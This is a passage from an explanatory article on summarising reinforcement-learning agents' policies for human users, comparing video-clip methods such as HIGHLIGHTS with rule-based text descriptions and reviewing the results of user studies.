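# Showing or describing an agent's behaviour: video of its runs and written rules about what it will do

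## The choice between showing runs and stating rules

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a robot vacuum, a program that plays a video game or a software assistant that places orders. A policy summary is a short presentation of how an agent behaves, for people who have to choose it, supervise it or work alongside it. Researchers have mostly built these summaries from either recordings of the agent at work or text that describes what it does in different kinds of situation.

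The need to know what an agent will do is clearest when someone is about to entrust something to it. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood released trading agents to millions of its users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer considering one would want to know what it will do with her money if the market falls by a tenth in a morning. Someone buying a home robot would likewise want to know how it will handle her dishes. 1X's sales page, *NEO Home Robot*, gives 2026 as the year of the first deliveries to homes.

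She cannot watch everything the agent does, because most of the situations that worry her have not happened yet. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) give the example of a tyre exploding on the car ahead. Even a very experienced driver has probably never seen this, yet a self-driving car's software has to do something when it happens. Reading the code would not help her much either. A learned agent's behaviour depends largely on numbers set in training, and people are bad at working out behaviour from a design even when they can read it. Amir and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed in 1983 that users' mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, that users struggle to "run" these models forward, and that they confuse the models of different systems.

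### States, actions and policies

Most of this research describes agents using a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. For example, a robot might have to take a cup from the living-room table to the kitchen sink. A world state is a full description of the situation at one moment, as the agent represents it. Here it consists of three facts: where the cup is (on the table, in the gripper, in the sink or in pieces on the floor), which of the two rooms the robot is in, and whether its battery is charged or low. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The robot has four actions: grasp, drive to the other room, put down and recharge.

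Rewards are numbers that define the job. Suppose every action subtracts 1, putting a cup in the sink adds 10, breaking a cup subtracts 20, and the job ends in either case. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Suppose that grasping works nine times in ten, and otherwise the cup falls and breaks. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne's *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019), the journal version of their proposal, describes the process using a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*: *S* × *A* → ℝ, and a function *Tr*(*s′*, *a*, *s*) for the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*.

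A policy is the mapping from world states to actions that fixes how the agent behaves. For the cup robot it is a table with at most sixteen lines. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states with the actions taken in them, in other words a stretch of an actual run. One trajectory goes grasp, drive, put down, and earns 10 − 3 = 7. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. With the battery charged and the cup within reach, grasping has a Q-value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−21) = 4.2. Driving to the kitchen empty-handed and coming back for the cup has a Q-value of 2.2, since the detour costs two actions. (Many agents see only part of the state and choose partly at random, so Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, define a policy more generally, as a mapping from observations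 to probabilities over actions.)

Anyone can read a table of sixteen lines, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and thirty such facts give more than a billion. Reading that table at one line a second would take thirty-four years. Any summary of a realistic agent therefore leaves out nearly everything, and the technical problem is choosing what to keep. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) represents a summary as a set of *k* trajectories, each *l* states long, where *k* is as many as a person can be expected to watch. The 2019 paper also covers the reverse problem of finding the smallest summary that meets a fixed guarantee, such as how much of the state space it must cover.

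### One decision or the whole policy

Explaining why an agent did something is different from predicting what it will do. Amir and colleagues use a medical example. A local explanation gives the reasons an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary describes a range of patients' conditions and the treatment the agent would assign for each. A doctor who must answer for yesterday's prescription needs the local explanation. A hospital needs the global summary before it decides whether to install the agent.

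Explainable AI has done much more to explain single decisions than to explain an agent's overall policy. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the field's early focus on classifiers, which make one decision and stop. Methods from that period can identify the features behind a single action, but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Baier and colleagues still list how to communicate a complicated policy as an open question.

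### The proposal of 2018

The 2018 paper appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas. It sets out an agenda and reports no experiment of its own. Its suggestion about form takes up two sentences. For physical agents, such as self-driving cars and home robots, Amir and colleagues thought it might be more helpful to show actual behaviour, for instance in a video of the agent's runs. For virtual agents, which act only through software, such as one that gives investment advice, they thought users might prefer text, typically "in the form of rules to be applied over sets of world-states".

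The 2019 journal version keeps the video and describes it as a sequence of short clips, each showing the agent in a given situation. For the investment adviser, Amir and colleagues now suggest a textual or static visual summary instead of rules. The visual summary might show plots of financial trends and other key events, with the agent's actions listed beside them.

This change is bigger than it looks, because a rule covers every state that meets its condition, including states the agent has never been in. A plot with an action beside it covers one situation, and the reader has to generalise from it, much as she would from a video clip. The new wording also fits the rest of the proposal better. Both versions define a summary as a demonstration of behaviour in selected states and contrast that with presenting the underlying decision model, such as a decision tree. The old wording blurred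 this contrast, since a list of rules over sets of states is similar to a decision tree.

The framework has three components, and form is only one part of it. The first component chooses the states. Amir and colleagues want states where the decision matters, such as when a search-and-rescue robot is about to do something that could bring down a wall. They also want variety, some regard for how often a state comes up, and, when the user is choosing between agents, states where the agents would act differently. HIGHLIGHTS, their own early method for choosing states, ranks them by the gap between the best and worst Q-values.

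Another component represents the chosen states in terms the user understands. The rescue robot works from raw sensor readings, which domain experts might reduce to a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The last component, the interface, determines how the summary looks. It should also let the user direct what the summary covers, for example by asking for the riskiest situations, or by describing a rescue scenario and asking what the robot would do in it.

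Both papers raise the question of how to give people enough context about the states in a summary without overwhelming them with unimportant low-level detail, but neither answers it. This is difficult because which details are important depends on what goes wrong. The force in the cup robot's gripper is an unimportant detail to its owner until it explains why cups broke.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still draws on both papers in its account of policy summaries, although the work it covers is no longer limited to clips. One method summarises a policy as a partial order of landmarks, the milestones that the agent tries to reach.

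### What the proposal takes for granted

The advice about form depends on assumptions about people and agents that neither paper tests. The easiest way to examine them is to write up the cup robot's policy in different forms.

A video summary might include a clip in which the robot, with the cup in its gripper, stops and recharges. The viewer sees what happened but has to guess why. A rule summary would contain the line "if the battery is low, recharge". This rule replaces every entry in the table where the battery is low, and it gives the cause, which video can't show.

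People can understand some physical behaviour by sight, and are very good at judging paths, distances and clumsiness this way. Baier and colleagues note that roboticists even design movements so that an onlooker can tell what the robot intends, which is an advantage of having a body. But an onlooker can't see battery levels, or what the robot would have done if the cup had been full.

The weakest of the assumptions is that *virtual behaviour has no natural picture*. A game-playing agent is as virtual as an investment adviser, yet people can watch it on a screen. HIGHLIGHTS itself makes video summaries of a virtual agent, a Pac-Man player. Showing behaviour seems to depend on whether the states that drive the agent's decisions can go into a picture that people already know how to read, and whether the agent has a body is at best a rough guide to that. The 2019 version partly concedes this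 by offering plots for the investment adviser. Baier and colleagues go further, holding that no explanation method from planning, reinforcement learning or robotics is in principle confined to its own field. They attribute the differences in practice to what information a system has available and which problems its builders find pressing.

The last belief is that *people can read rules and apply them*. A rule is built from predicates, yes-or-no statements about a world state such as "the battery is low". The reader has to know what each predicate means, check it against the situation and notice when two rules both seem to fit. This is easy with one rule and one cup. For a trading agent, a faithful rule summary, meaning one that closely matches what the agent does, might need hundreds of conditions, and a short one would be wrong in places. Admoni and colleagues write that rules and decision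 trees often "collapse" in environments where states have many dimensions or the agent sees only part of the state. Their paper introduces a competing method, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, but the trade-off between accuracy and length is real. Research on rules continues. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical descriptions of policies in settings that range from a road intersection to teams of cooperating agents, and scores the results with measures that need no human participants.

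### Rules and narratives

The word "text" in the 2018 proposal covers two very different kinds of summary. A rule summary states which action the agent takes in which set of world states. A narrative summary describes the agent's tendencies in prose, without exact conditions. For the cup robot, it might read, "The robot looks after its battery and usually takes the shortest way to the cup."

Narrative summaries became practical with large language models. SySLLM, a method by Admoni and colleagues, runs the agent for a number of episodes, writes a short caption for each observation and action, and has a language model write an overall account from the captions. The model wrote that one agent, which had to find a key and unlock a door, turns towards the nearest key or door once it has identified one. It wrote that another agent, with a narrower field of view, keeps to the right-hand wall.

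The difference shows when somebody checks the text. They can test a rule by finding a state that meets its condition and seeing what the agent does there, and a single exception refutes the rule. A claim about what the agent "usually" does cannot be tested this way. An earlier text of the same study, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), had researchers compare the narratives with videos of the agents. They confirmed most of the points, for an average precision of 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all rejected the sentence that one agent "frequently checks for walls". That error is a problem because the sentence is plausible. The border between the two forms is not sharp, though, since "keeps to the right-hand wall" is almost a rule.

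### How researchers measure understanding

To learn whether a summary works, somebody has to test people who have seen it. The 2019 paper has a long list of measures, and Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the strengths and weaknesses of several. These are the main ones:

| Measure | What the participant does | Weak point |
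|---|---|---|
| Predicting actions | Says what the agent will do next in a given state | Guessing can succeed; one action reveals little about a long run |
| Identifying the goal | Picks the agent's aim from a list | Needs several agents, each trained for a different aim |
| Choosing the better agent | Says which of two agents will do better at the task | One visible blunder can settle it |
| Matching a summary to an agent | Picks out the described agent from several recordings | One distinctive habit is enough |
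| Rated preference | Scores the summary for clarity, usefulness or satisfaction | Records an opinion, and depends on the wording of the question |
| Confidence | Says how sure she is of an answer | Means little until set against accuracy |
| Workload | Fills in a questionnaire about mental effort | A light load may mean she learned little |

These measures regularly disagree. Admoni and colleagues showed 192 participants both a narrative summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of an agent, and 75.5 percent preferred the text. When participants then matched a summary to the right agent, those with text and those with video did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference on any of the three questions.

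The split is wider in a study of Ms. Pac-Man agents. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents for four different aims, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's aim. Two of the explanations were a video clip of the agent in a similar situation and a description in words of its next action. Participants rated them almost equally for helping them understand, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but identified the aim 53.0 percent of the time with the video and 28.7 percent with the description. Guessing would give 25 percent. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who said they were very confident in an answer based on the description were right 20.8 percent of the time, although there were only 48 such answers.

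People can also be satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), who were learning about Social Security choices, reported satisfaction with such explanations, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test results. Letting each user pick the form she likes does not seem safe either. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the participants who preferred maps of important features did not perform best with them. That study had only 30 participants, so it is weak evidence that preference never matters, but it gives no support to the idea that people know which form teaches them most.

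Prediction also has gaps as a measure of understanding, which weakens the case for dropping the ratings and relying on it alone. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations of a simulated classifier and varied how faithful the explanations were. (The classifier makes single decisions, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.) Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used. They could presumably keep predicting correctly until their pattern and the real one gave different answers. More faithful explanations also didn't always improve understanding. Prediction accuracy fell when explanations were 70 percent correct instead of fully correct, but it fell no further at 55 percent, and even with fully correct explanations only some participants predicted well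 above chance.

The purpose of the summary also matters. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, found that summaries made for one agent at a time work poorly for choosing between two. Participants did better with clips of situations where the two agents would act differently. Such clips may be a poor guide to how either agent usually behaves.

The most awkward problem in comparing video with rules is that the test itself can favour one form. Rules name actions, so when participants are asked what the agent will do next, those given rules can partly look up the answer, while those shown clips have to infer it. Gyevnar and Towers raise a version of this worry, arguing that asking people to predict the next action proves little if the explanation already contains it. Asking which agent will perform better probably favours video, since viewers can immediately see a robot drop a cup. Gyevnar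 and Towers recommend that every study include a group who get no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing.

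## Video clips of a Pac-Man agent

HIGHLIGHTS makes a video summary by picking a few short clips from many games an agent has played. Amir and Amir (2018) tried it on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and asked people which of two players was better, a kind of question that probably favours video. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, is still the usual benchmark for video summaries, and Admoni and colleagues compared their narratives with videos it produced.

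Pac-Man runs through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase it. An ordinary pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet is worth 50. For a short time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. A strong player therefore lets the ghosts come close before eating a power pellet, then eats the ghosts.

Most of an unedited recording of an agent will be dull, and a bored viewer may stop watching before anything informative happens. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. They compare HIGHLIGHTS to the reels that sports scouts make of promising players, but those reels tend to show only successes, and Amir and Amir wanted to include failures too.

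### Scoring each moment

The algorithm needs a number for how much is at stake in each state. Amir and Amir call this number the state's importance. It is the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values there:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The maximum and the minimum are both over the actions *a* available in state *s*.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost just below it. The agent's Q-values are 300 for going up, 290 for left, 280 for right and 40 for going down into the ghost, so the importance is 300 − 40 = 260. A little later Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, where going left has a Q-value of 305 and going right 290, so the importance is only 15. The agent's prospects are slightly better in the corridor, but its choice there hardly matters, so HIGHLIGHTS gives much higher priority to showing the junction.

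### From scores to a video

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through simulated games and picks the clips as it goes. In the experiments, Amir and Amir used 50 games and asked for five clips of 40 states each. At every step of a game, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the latest state and action to a list of the last 40 and drops the oldest entry.
2. It computes the importance of the state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets in only by beating the least important clip there, which then drops out.
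4. Once a state has a place, the game continues for ten more states, and the algorithm then saves the list as a clip. The clip has 29 states before the key moment, the moment itself and ten states after it.
5. For 50 states after a key moment, no other state can get in. This stops the clips from overlapping.

The clips include the surrounding states because a single action means little by itself. Amir and Amir point out that a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of footage of a self-driving car.

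Because of the waiting period, if HIGHLIGHTS saves a state with an importance of 100 and one with 260 comes up twenty states later, it skips the more important one. Amir and Amir accepted a single pass because it takes less time and memory, and because it can run while the agent is still training. Over fifty games, there will usually be other chances to save a similar state.

Another problem is that the five most important states may be very similar. Suppose the summary contains four clips of narrow escapes from ghosts, with importance scores between 250 and 270, and one clip of Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with a score of 120. If another narrow escape then scores 265, basic HIGHLIGHTS drops the pellet clip because it has the lowest score, and the viewer sees five narrow escapes.

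HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing the new state only with the clip whose key state is most similar to it. Similarity can be measured, for instance, by the distance between the lists of numbers that describe the two states. In the example, the new escape either replaces an old escape or is left out, and the pellet clip stays.

### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which one they wanted to play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

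The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of making a video. One used the first five stretches of play, as if the viewer had started watching and run out of time. The other used five random stretches, which mostly show common situations. Every participant judged all three pairs of agents with all three kinds of video.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) for two kinds of video. The odds ratio was 12.09 for HIGHLIGHTS against the opening minutes and 2.38 for HIGHLIGHTS against random clips. For someone with an even chance of being right after watching the other video, these ratios mean being right about 92 percent and 70 percent of the time, respectively, with HIGHLIGHTS.

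HIGHLIGHTS was far better than the opening minutes and moderately better than random clips. Its advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair of agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think the 200-game and 2,000-game agents differed so much that random clips were enough to tell them apart, while the 200-game and 400-game agents were hard to distinguish with any video.

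The opening minutes misled participants most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the strongest agent as risky, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game first. Amir and Amir suspect that it did take more risks early on. The opening minutes also didn't show the purpose of those risks, which was to lure ghosts towards a power pellet and eat them, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS video did.

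A second experiment, with 48 new participants, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and dropped the opening-minutes condition. The odds ratio against random clips was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two versions differed significantly only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where the odds ratio was 4.2 in favour of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

The reasons participants gave make that last result less impressive. Many said they had rejected the 200-game agent because a ghost caught it in one of the clips, or had picked the 400-game agent because they saw it eat ghosts. They were right, but a 400-game agent gets caught too, and if its video had shown that, they might well have picked the 200-game agent. Although the experiments had many participants, they apparently used only one HIGHLIGHTS video for each agent, so luck in the choice of clips could matter a lot. Amir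 and Amir also didn't ask anyone to predict what an agent would do next, which they list as a measure for future work.

Here too, participants' confidence did not rise with their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS again led to more correct answers than random clips, but not to more confidence. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out. I find this plausible for video in general, because a clip looks complete even when something important is missing.

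### What a handful of clips leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS calculates a state's importance from the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. If an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, all its moves next to a ghost will have similar Q-values. The state will then have low importance, and the video will probably leave it out, even though a prospective user needs to see it. Participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS videos to the alternatives only for the best-trained agent, and one possible explanation Amir and Amir give is that the other two agents had less accurate Q-values. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which should help as long as the agents don't all make the same mistake.

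Viewers also can't tell how common a situation is. Someone who sees five narrow escapes doesn't know whether they come from five games or fifty, and may conclude that the agent is always in trouble. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, saw this problem in a pilot study with a simulated car. Participants who had seen a summary with collisions tended to match it to other scenes with collisions, regardless of the car's speed or how often it changed lanes.

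Random clips better reflect how the agent spends its time, since a situation that takes up half of that time will take up about half of the clips. They are worse at catching rare moments with serious consequences, and five clips are too few to show both typical behaviour and rare moments well. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses other criteria besides the gap in Q-values to select a wider range of clips, in order to show an agent's limitations as well as its abilities. A wider selection still has to fit into a video short enough for people to watch in full. When Menkes and colleagues tried summaries of seven episodes, participants found them too long.

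Clips can only show runs that have happened, which is their most basic limit. If no tyre explodes in fifty simulated drives, the viewer has to guess how the agent would respond to one from whatever emergencies she saw.

There is also some evidence that choosing clips by importance helps less in other settings. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, participants had to work out what different agents preferred, such as speed or the right-hand lane. They did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with randomly chosen ones when the agents played Pac-Man, but there was no significant difference when the agents drove cars on a simulated highway. Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of clips to matter.

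### Adding detail to the clips

A clip shows what the agent did, but not which parts of the screen affected its decision. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tried to add this information using saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that a neural network relies on. Their study directly tests whether more low-level detail improves a video summary.

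Huber and colleagues' agents were neural networks that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man from the screen's pixels, whereas the 2018 agents had used seven hand-made features. To make a saliency map, Huber and colleagues started from the Q-value of the chosen action and worked backwards through the network. At each layer they divided the value among the units that had contributed to it, until every pixel had a share. In most of the image-processing layers, they passed the whole share to the strongest contributor, which kept the marked area small. They coloured the marked pixels green in the video.

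Huber and colleagues also had to change the importance formula. The Atari game has nine joystick actions, several of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents had a clear bias against some of them. The Q-values for neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, so the worst action's Q-value is a poor measure of what is at stake. They therefore used the gap between the Q-values of the best and *second-best* actions.

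This changes which moments rank as important. At the invented junction above, where only one of the four moves leads into the ghost, the gap falls from 260 to 300 − 290 = 10. In the corridor it is still 15, so the corridor now ranks higher. The new formula gives high scores to states with a single good move, but it can give a low score to a state with a single disastrous move. A user worried about accidents might therefore prefer the old formula, if the agent's low Q-values were reliable enough.

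Of the three agents, one got the game's normal rewards, one got a reward only for power pellets, and one got the normal rewards plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Huber and colleagues divided 133 participants into four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without the green overlay. Each video had five clips, each with ten states on either side of the key moment.

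Participants did two tasks. They named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for good choices and losing points for bad ones. They also chose the better player in three pairs. These are the average results:

| Clips | Overlay | Score for naming objects, all three agents | Correct choices of the better player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
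| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered much more than the overlay. Without the overlay, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than random clips on both tasks (p = 0.008 for naming objects and p = 0.014 for choosing the player). With the overlay, it was significantly better only at naming objects. The overlay did not significantly improve any result. Huber and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that the overlay would matter more than the choice of clips when people analysed an agent's strategy.

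The overlay may even have done harm. When random clips had it, the score for naming objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test in the opposite direction would have given roughly 0.035. This is one comparison among several, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it is a reason to suspect that extra detail can do harm.

Several things seem to have gone wrong. The clips lasted only about three seconds (21 states, at four frames per state and 30 frames a second), which is not long to follow Pac-Man, the ghosts and a moving green patch, even with a pause button. Participants mentioned the overlay in fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave for their analysis of a strategy.

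People also didn't know how to judge the quality of play from the green patches. In pilot studies, some mistook an agent that had not yet learned what to look at for a good one, because its attention was spread over the maze and it seemed to be considering more information. The maps themselves were only partly faithful, because they reflected what the network had learned but did not distinguish well between the actions it might take.

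The overlay did make participants more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area right around Pac-Man. Among participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, written descriptions of the agents' strategies scored 2.13 with the overlay and 1.50 without it, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.088). Participants who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when choosing a player, but each group had only four or five of them. Huber and colleagues concluded that raw saliency maps might suit people who debug agents better than people who use them. They proposed showing the maps only when the viewer asks for them.

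### Clips where two agents disagree

If the choice of clips matters this much, it makes sense to choose them to suit the viewer's decision. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips for each agent separately. If the same moments are important for two good agents and both do the same thing in them, their videos will look alike even if the agents differ almost everywhere else.

Amitai and Amir dealt with this by looking for states where two agents would choose different actions. Their algorithm lets one agent play and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the choices differ, the other agent plays on from that state for a few steps. The algorithm records what happens, rewinds to the disagreement and continues the original game. Later the agents swap roles, since the agent playing the original game determines which states come up.

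Most disagreements are trivial, such as whether to pass a lorry on the left or the right when both routes lead to the same place a few seconds later. The algorithm therefore scores a disagreement by where it leads. It puts both agents' Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' values for each final state, and takes the difference between the totals. If the agents value one final state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. If both agents end up in the same state, it scores zero.

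Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. Despite this gap, participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos did poorly. Many thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. Participants who watched disagreement clips did significantly better on all three pairs of agents, but were no more confident or satisfied.

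Disagreement clips were less clearly useful for showing agents' traits. In a second study, 45 people watched simulated cars and judged which of two had more of a given trait. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair of cars, mainly because one car's HIGHLIGHTS clips all happened to show it in the same lane. They did somewhat worse on another question. One car was rewarded for keeping its distance from the car ahead, but in some of the clips its lane happened to be empty, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was.

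The Frogger study also varied both which clips participants saw and how the clips were shown. Participants with disagreement clips saw both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, while those with HIGHLIGHTS saw two separate videos of different situations. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the shared screen. A 2025 experiment helps with this question because every group that saw a demonstration saw the agents side by side.

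### Judging an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied people who correct an agent and then decide whether the new version is better. The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants pointed out actions they disagreed with, and the system proposed a different policy that fitted their corrections. Solomon and colleagues told participants the new policy might be worse.

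Three groups of participants watched the old and new policies play the same board, rather than HIGHLIGHTS clips. One group saw the board they had just given feedback on, another saw a board picked at random, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group only read that the agent had been updated.

Among the 280 participants in the analysis, those who saw the board where the policies differed most were best at telling which policy was better across 18 boards, and they significantly outperformed those who saw a random board. Both groups had the same side-by-side display, so the choice of board must have made a difference by itself.

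The benefit was largest when the update had made the agent worse. Participants who saw the board with the biggest difference judged these updates correctly 72.7 percent of the time, while those who saw their own feedback board did so 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Watching the agent fix the mistake they had complained about presumably convinced them that it had improved in general. This group also rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback, which was right in a sense, because it did show the effect on that board.

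To find the board with the biggest difference, the system needs to know how much each outcome is worth to the user. Solomon and colleagues had fixed the points in advance, so it had this information, but it would be hard to get outside the experiment. Someone who corrects a home robot, for example, usually does so because its designers did not know exactly what she wanted.

### Knowing when to take over

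Menkes and colleagues chose videos for a person who supervises a self-driving car and may have to take the wheel. Participants watched five whole episodes of driving instead of short clips around key moments. To choose the episodes, the researchers trained a simple model on each candidate set and measured how well it predicted the agent's actions in other episodes. They reasoned that if a model could learn the agent's policy from a set, a person probably could too.

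The car drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway and badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or braked. After watching, participants saw pairs of paused scenes and said which one they would take over in. Those who had watched a high-scoring set of episodes did better than those who had watched a low-scoring set (n = 160, p = 0.02). This comparison is lenient, because the low-scoring set was a poor summary by the researchers' own measure. Without a group who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips or random episodes, it is hard to say how much this way of choosing episodes adds.

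### Letting the viewer choose

In all these methods, someone else chooses what the viewer sees. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer ask for clips instead. The viewer uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and the system searches a library of recordings for matches. For example, the viewer can ask for clips that start with the car in lane 1 behind another car and end with it in lane 4.

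In a test of ASQ-IT, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find out what made a simulated car start trying to hit other cars. The car did this when it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and the other five could go through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in order of importance.

After watching two example videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS students had the correct answer among their guesses, compared with two of the eight others. When the students then checked their guesses, three of the five gave up the correct answer for one that was only partly right, and their average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 out of 3. The average among ASQ-IT users rose from 1.0 to 1.9. These numbers are weak evidence, because there were so few students and a researcher sat next to them. The students' comments are more informative. One HIGHLIGHTS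 student said an earlier answer was "based on what I saw most", and another said that even a hundred videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed to *refute* a guess. Students also complained that the clips tended to show the moments near a crash without showing what caused it.

Better selection of clips can fix other weaknesses, but not this one. To find out what triggers a behaviour, a viewer needs to see cases with and without the suspected cause, so the cases she needs depend on what she suspects. No video made in advance can cover every suspicion. ASQ-IT can cover many more, but it is limited to the situations in its library, and the viewer has to know what to ask.

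She also has to phrase her question using predicates such as "behind" and "lane 2". In a separate test, Amitai and colleagues asked 40 people without training in logic to match such queries to clips and descriptions. About 90 percent of their answers were right on four of the six questions. Nearly all the mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring a condition that applied to the middle of the clip.

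## A robot controller described in rules

ASQ-IT lets people use predicates to ask about an agent, whereas an older system uses them to generate answers. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) logged what a robot's controller did and generated English sentences about when the robot takes each action. They had in mind people who work beside robots. Even if these people can open the control code, Hayes and Shah saw no guarantee that they would learn anything useful from it, especially if the robot's behaviour came from statistical training. A year later, Amir and colleagues recommended video for agents with bodies, which include these robots.

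### From a log to a sentence

A programmer marks the variables and functions in the controller that people may want to know about. While the robot works, the system logs the values of the marked variables, which describe the robot's state, and every call to a marked function, which shows what the robot did. The system doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions, so Hayes and Shah could apply it to hand-written conditional logic, to reinforcement learning that stores a value for every state and action, and to a neural network.

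The system turns the log into a graph. Each node is a state, and each arrow is an action that led from one state to the next, with a count of how often this happened. To answer "When do you inspect the part?", the system collects all the states in which inspecting was the robot's most frequent action.

There may be thousands of these states, so a list would be useless. Hayes and Shah instead describe each state with predicates. Each predicate is a small piece of test code paired with an English phrase, such as "the part is within reach". Every state becomes a row of true and false values, and states with the same row are identical in the description.

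The last step is to shorten the description. Hayes and Shah give an example with two predicates, C1 and C2, where the robot takes an action in these states:

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

The robot acts whether or not C1 is true, as long as C2 is false, so the whole expression reduces to "not C2".

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, does this systematically. It merges any two terms that differ in exactly one predicate into a single term without that predicate. It repeats this until no more terms can be merged, then picks the smallest set of terms that covers every state it has to describe.

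### Three predicates for an inspection robot

One of the robots in Hayes and Shah's paper inspects parts. Suppose that such a robot has three predicates and that its log covers 1,020 moments (all the numbers here are invented):

| Row | Within reach | Already inspected | Marked as suspect | Moments | Robot inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 400 | 380 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 40 | 40 |
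| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 390 | 15 |
| 5 | No | No | No | 120 | 0 |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | No | Yes | No | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 0 |

Inspecting is the most frequent action in rows 1, 2 and 3, so the algorithm starts with this expression:

(reach and not inspected and not suspect) or (reach and not inspected and suspect) or (reach and inspected and suspect)

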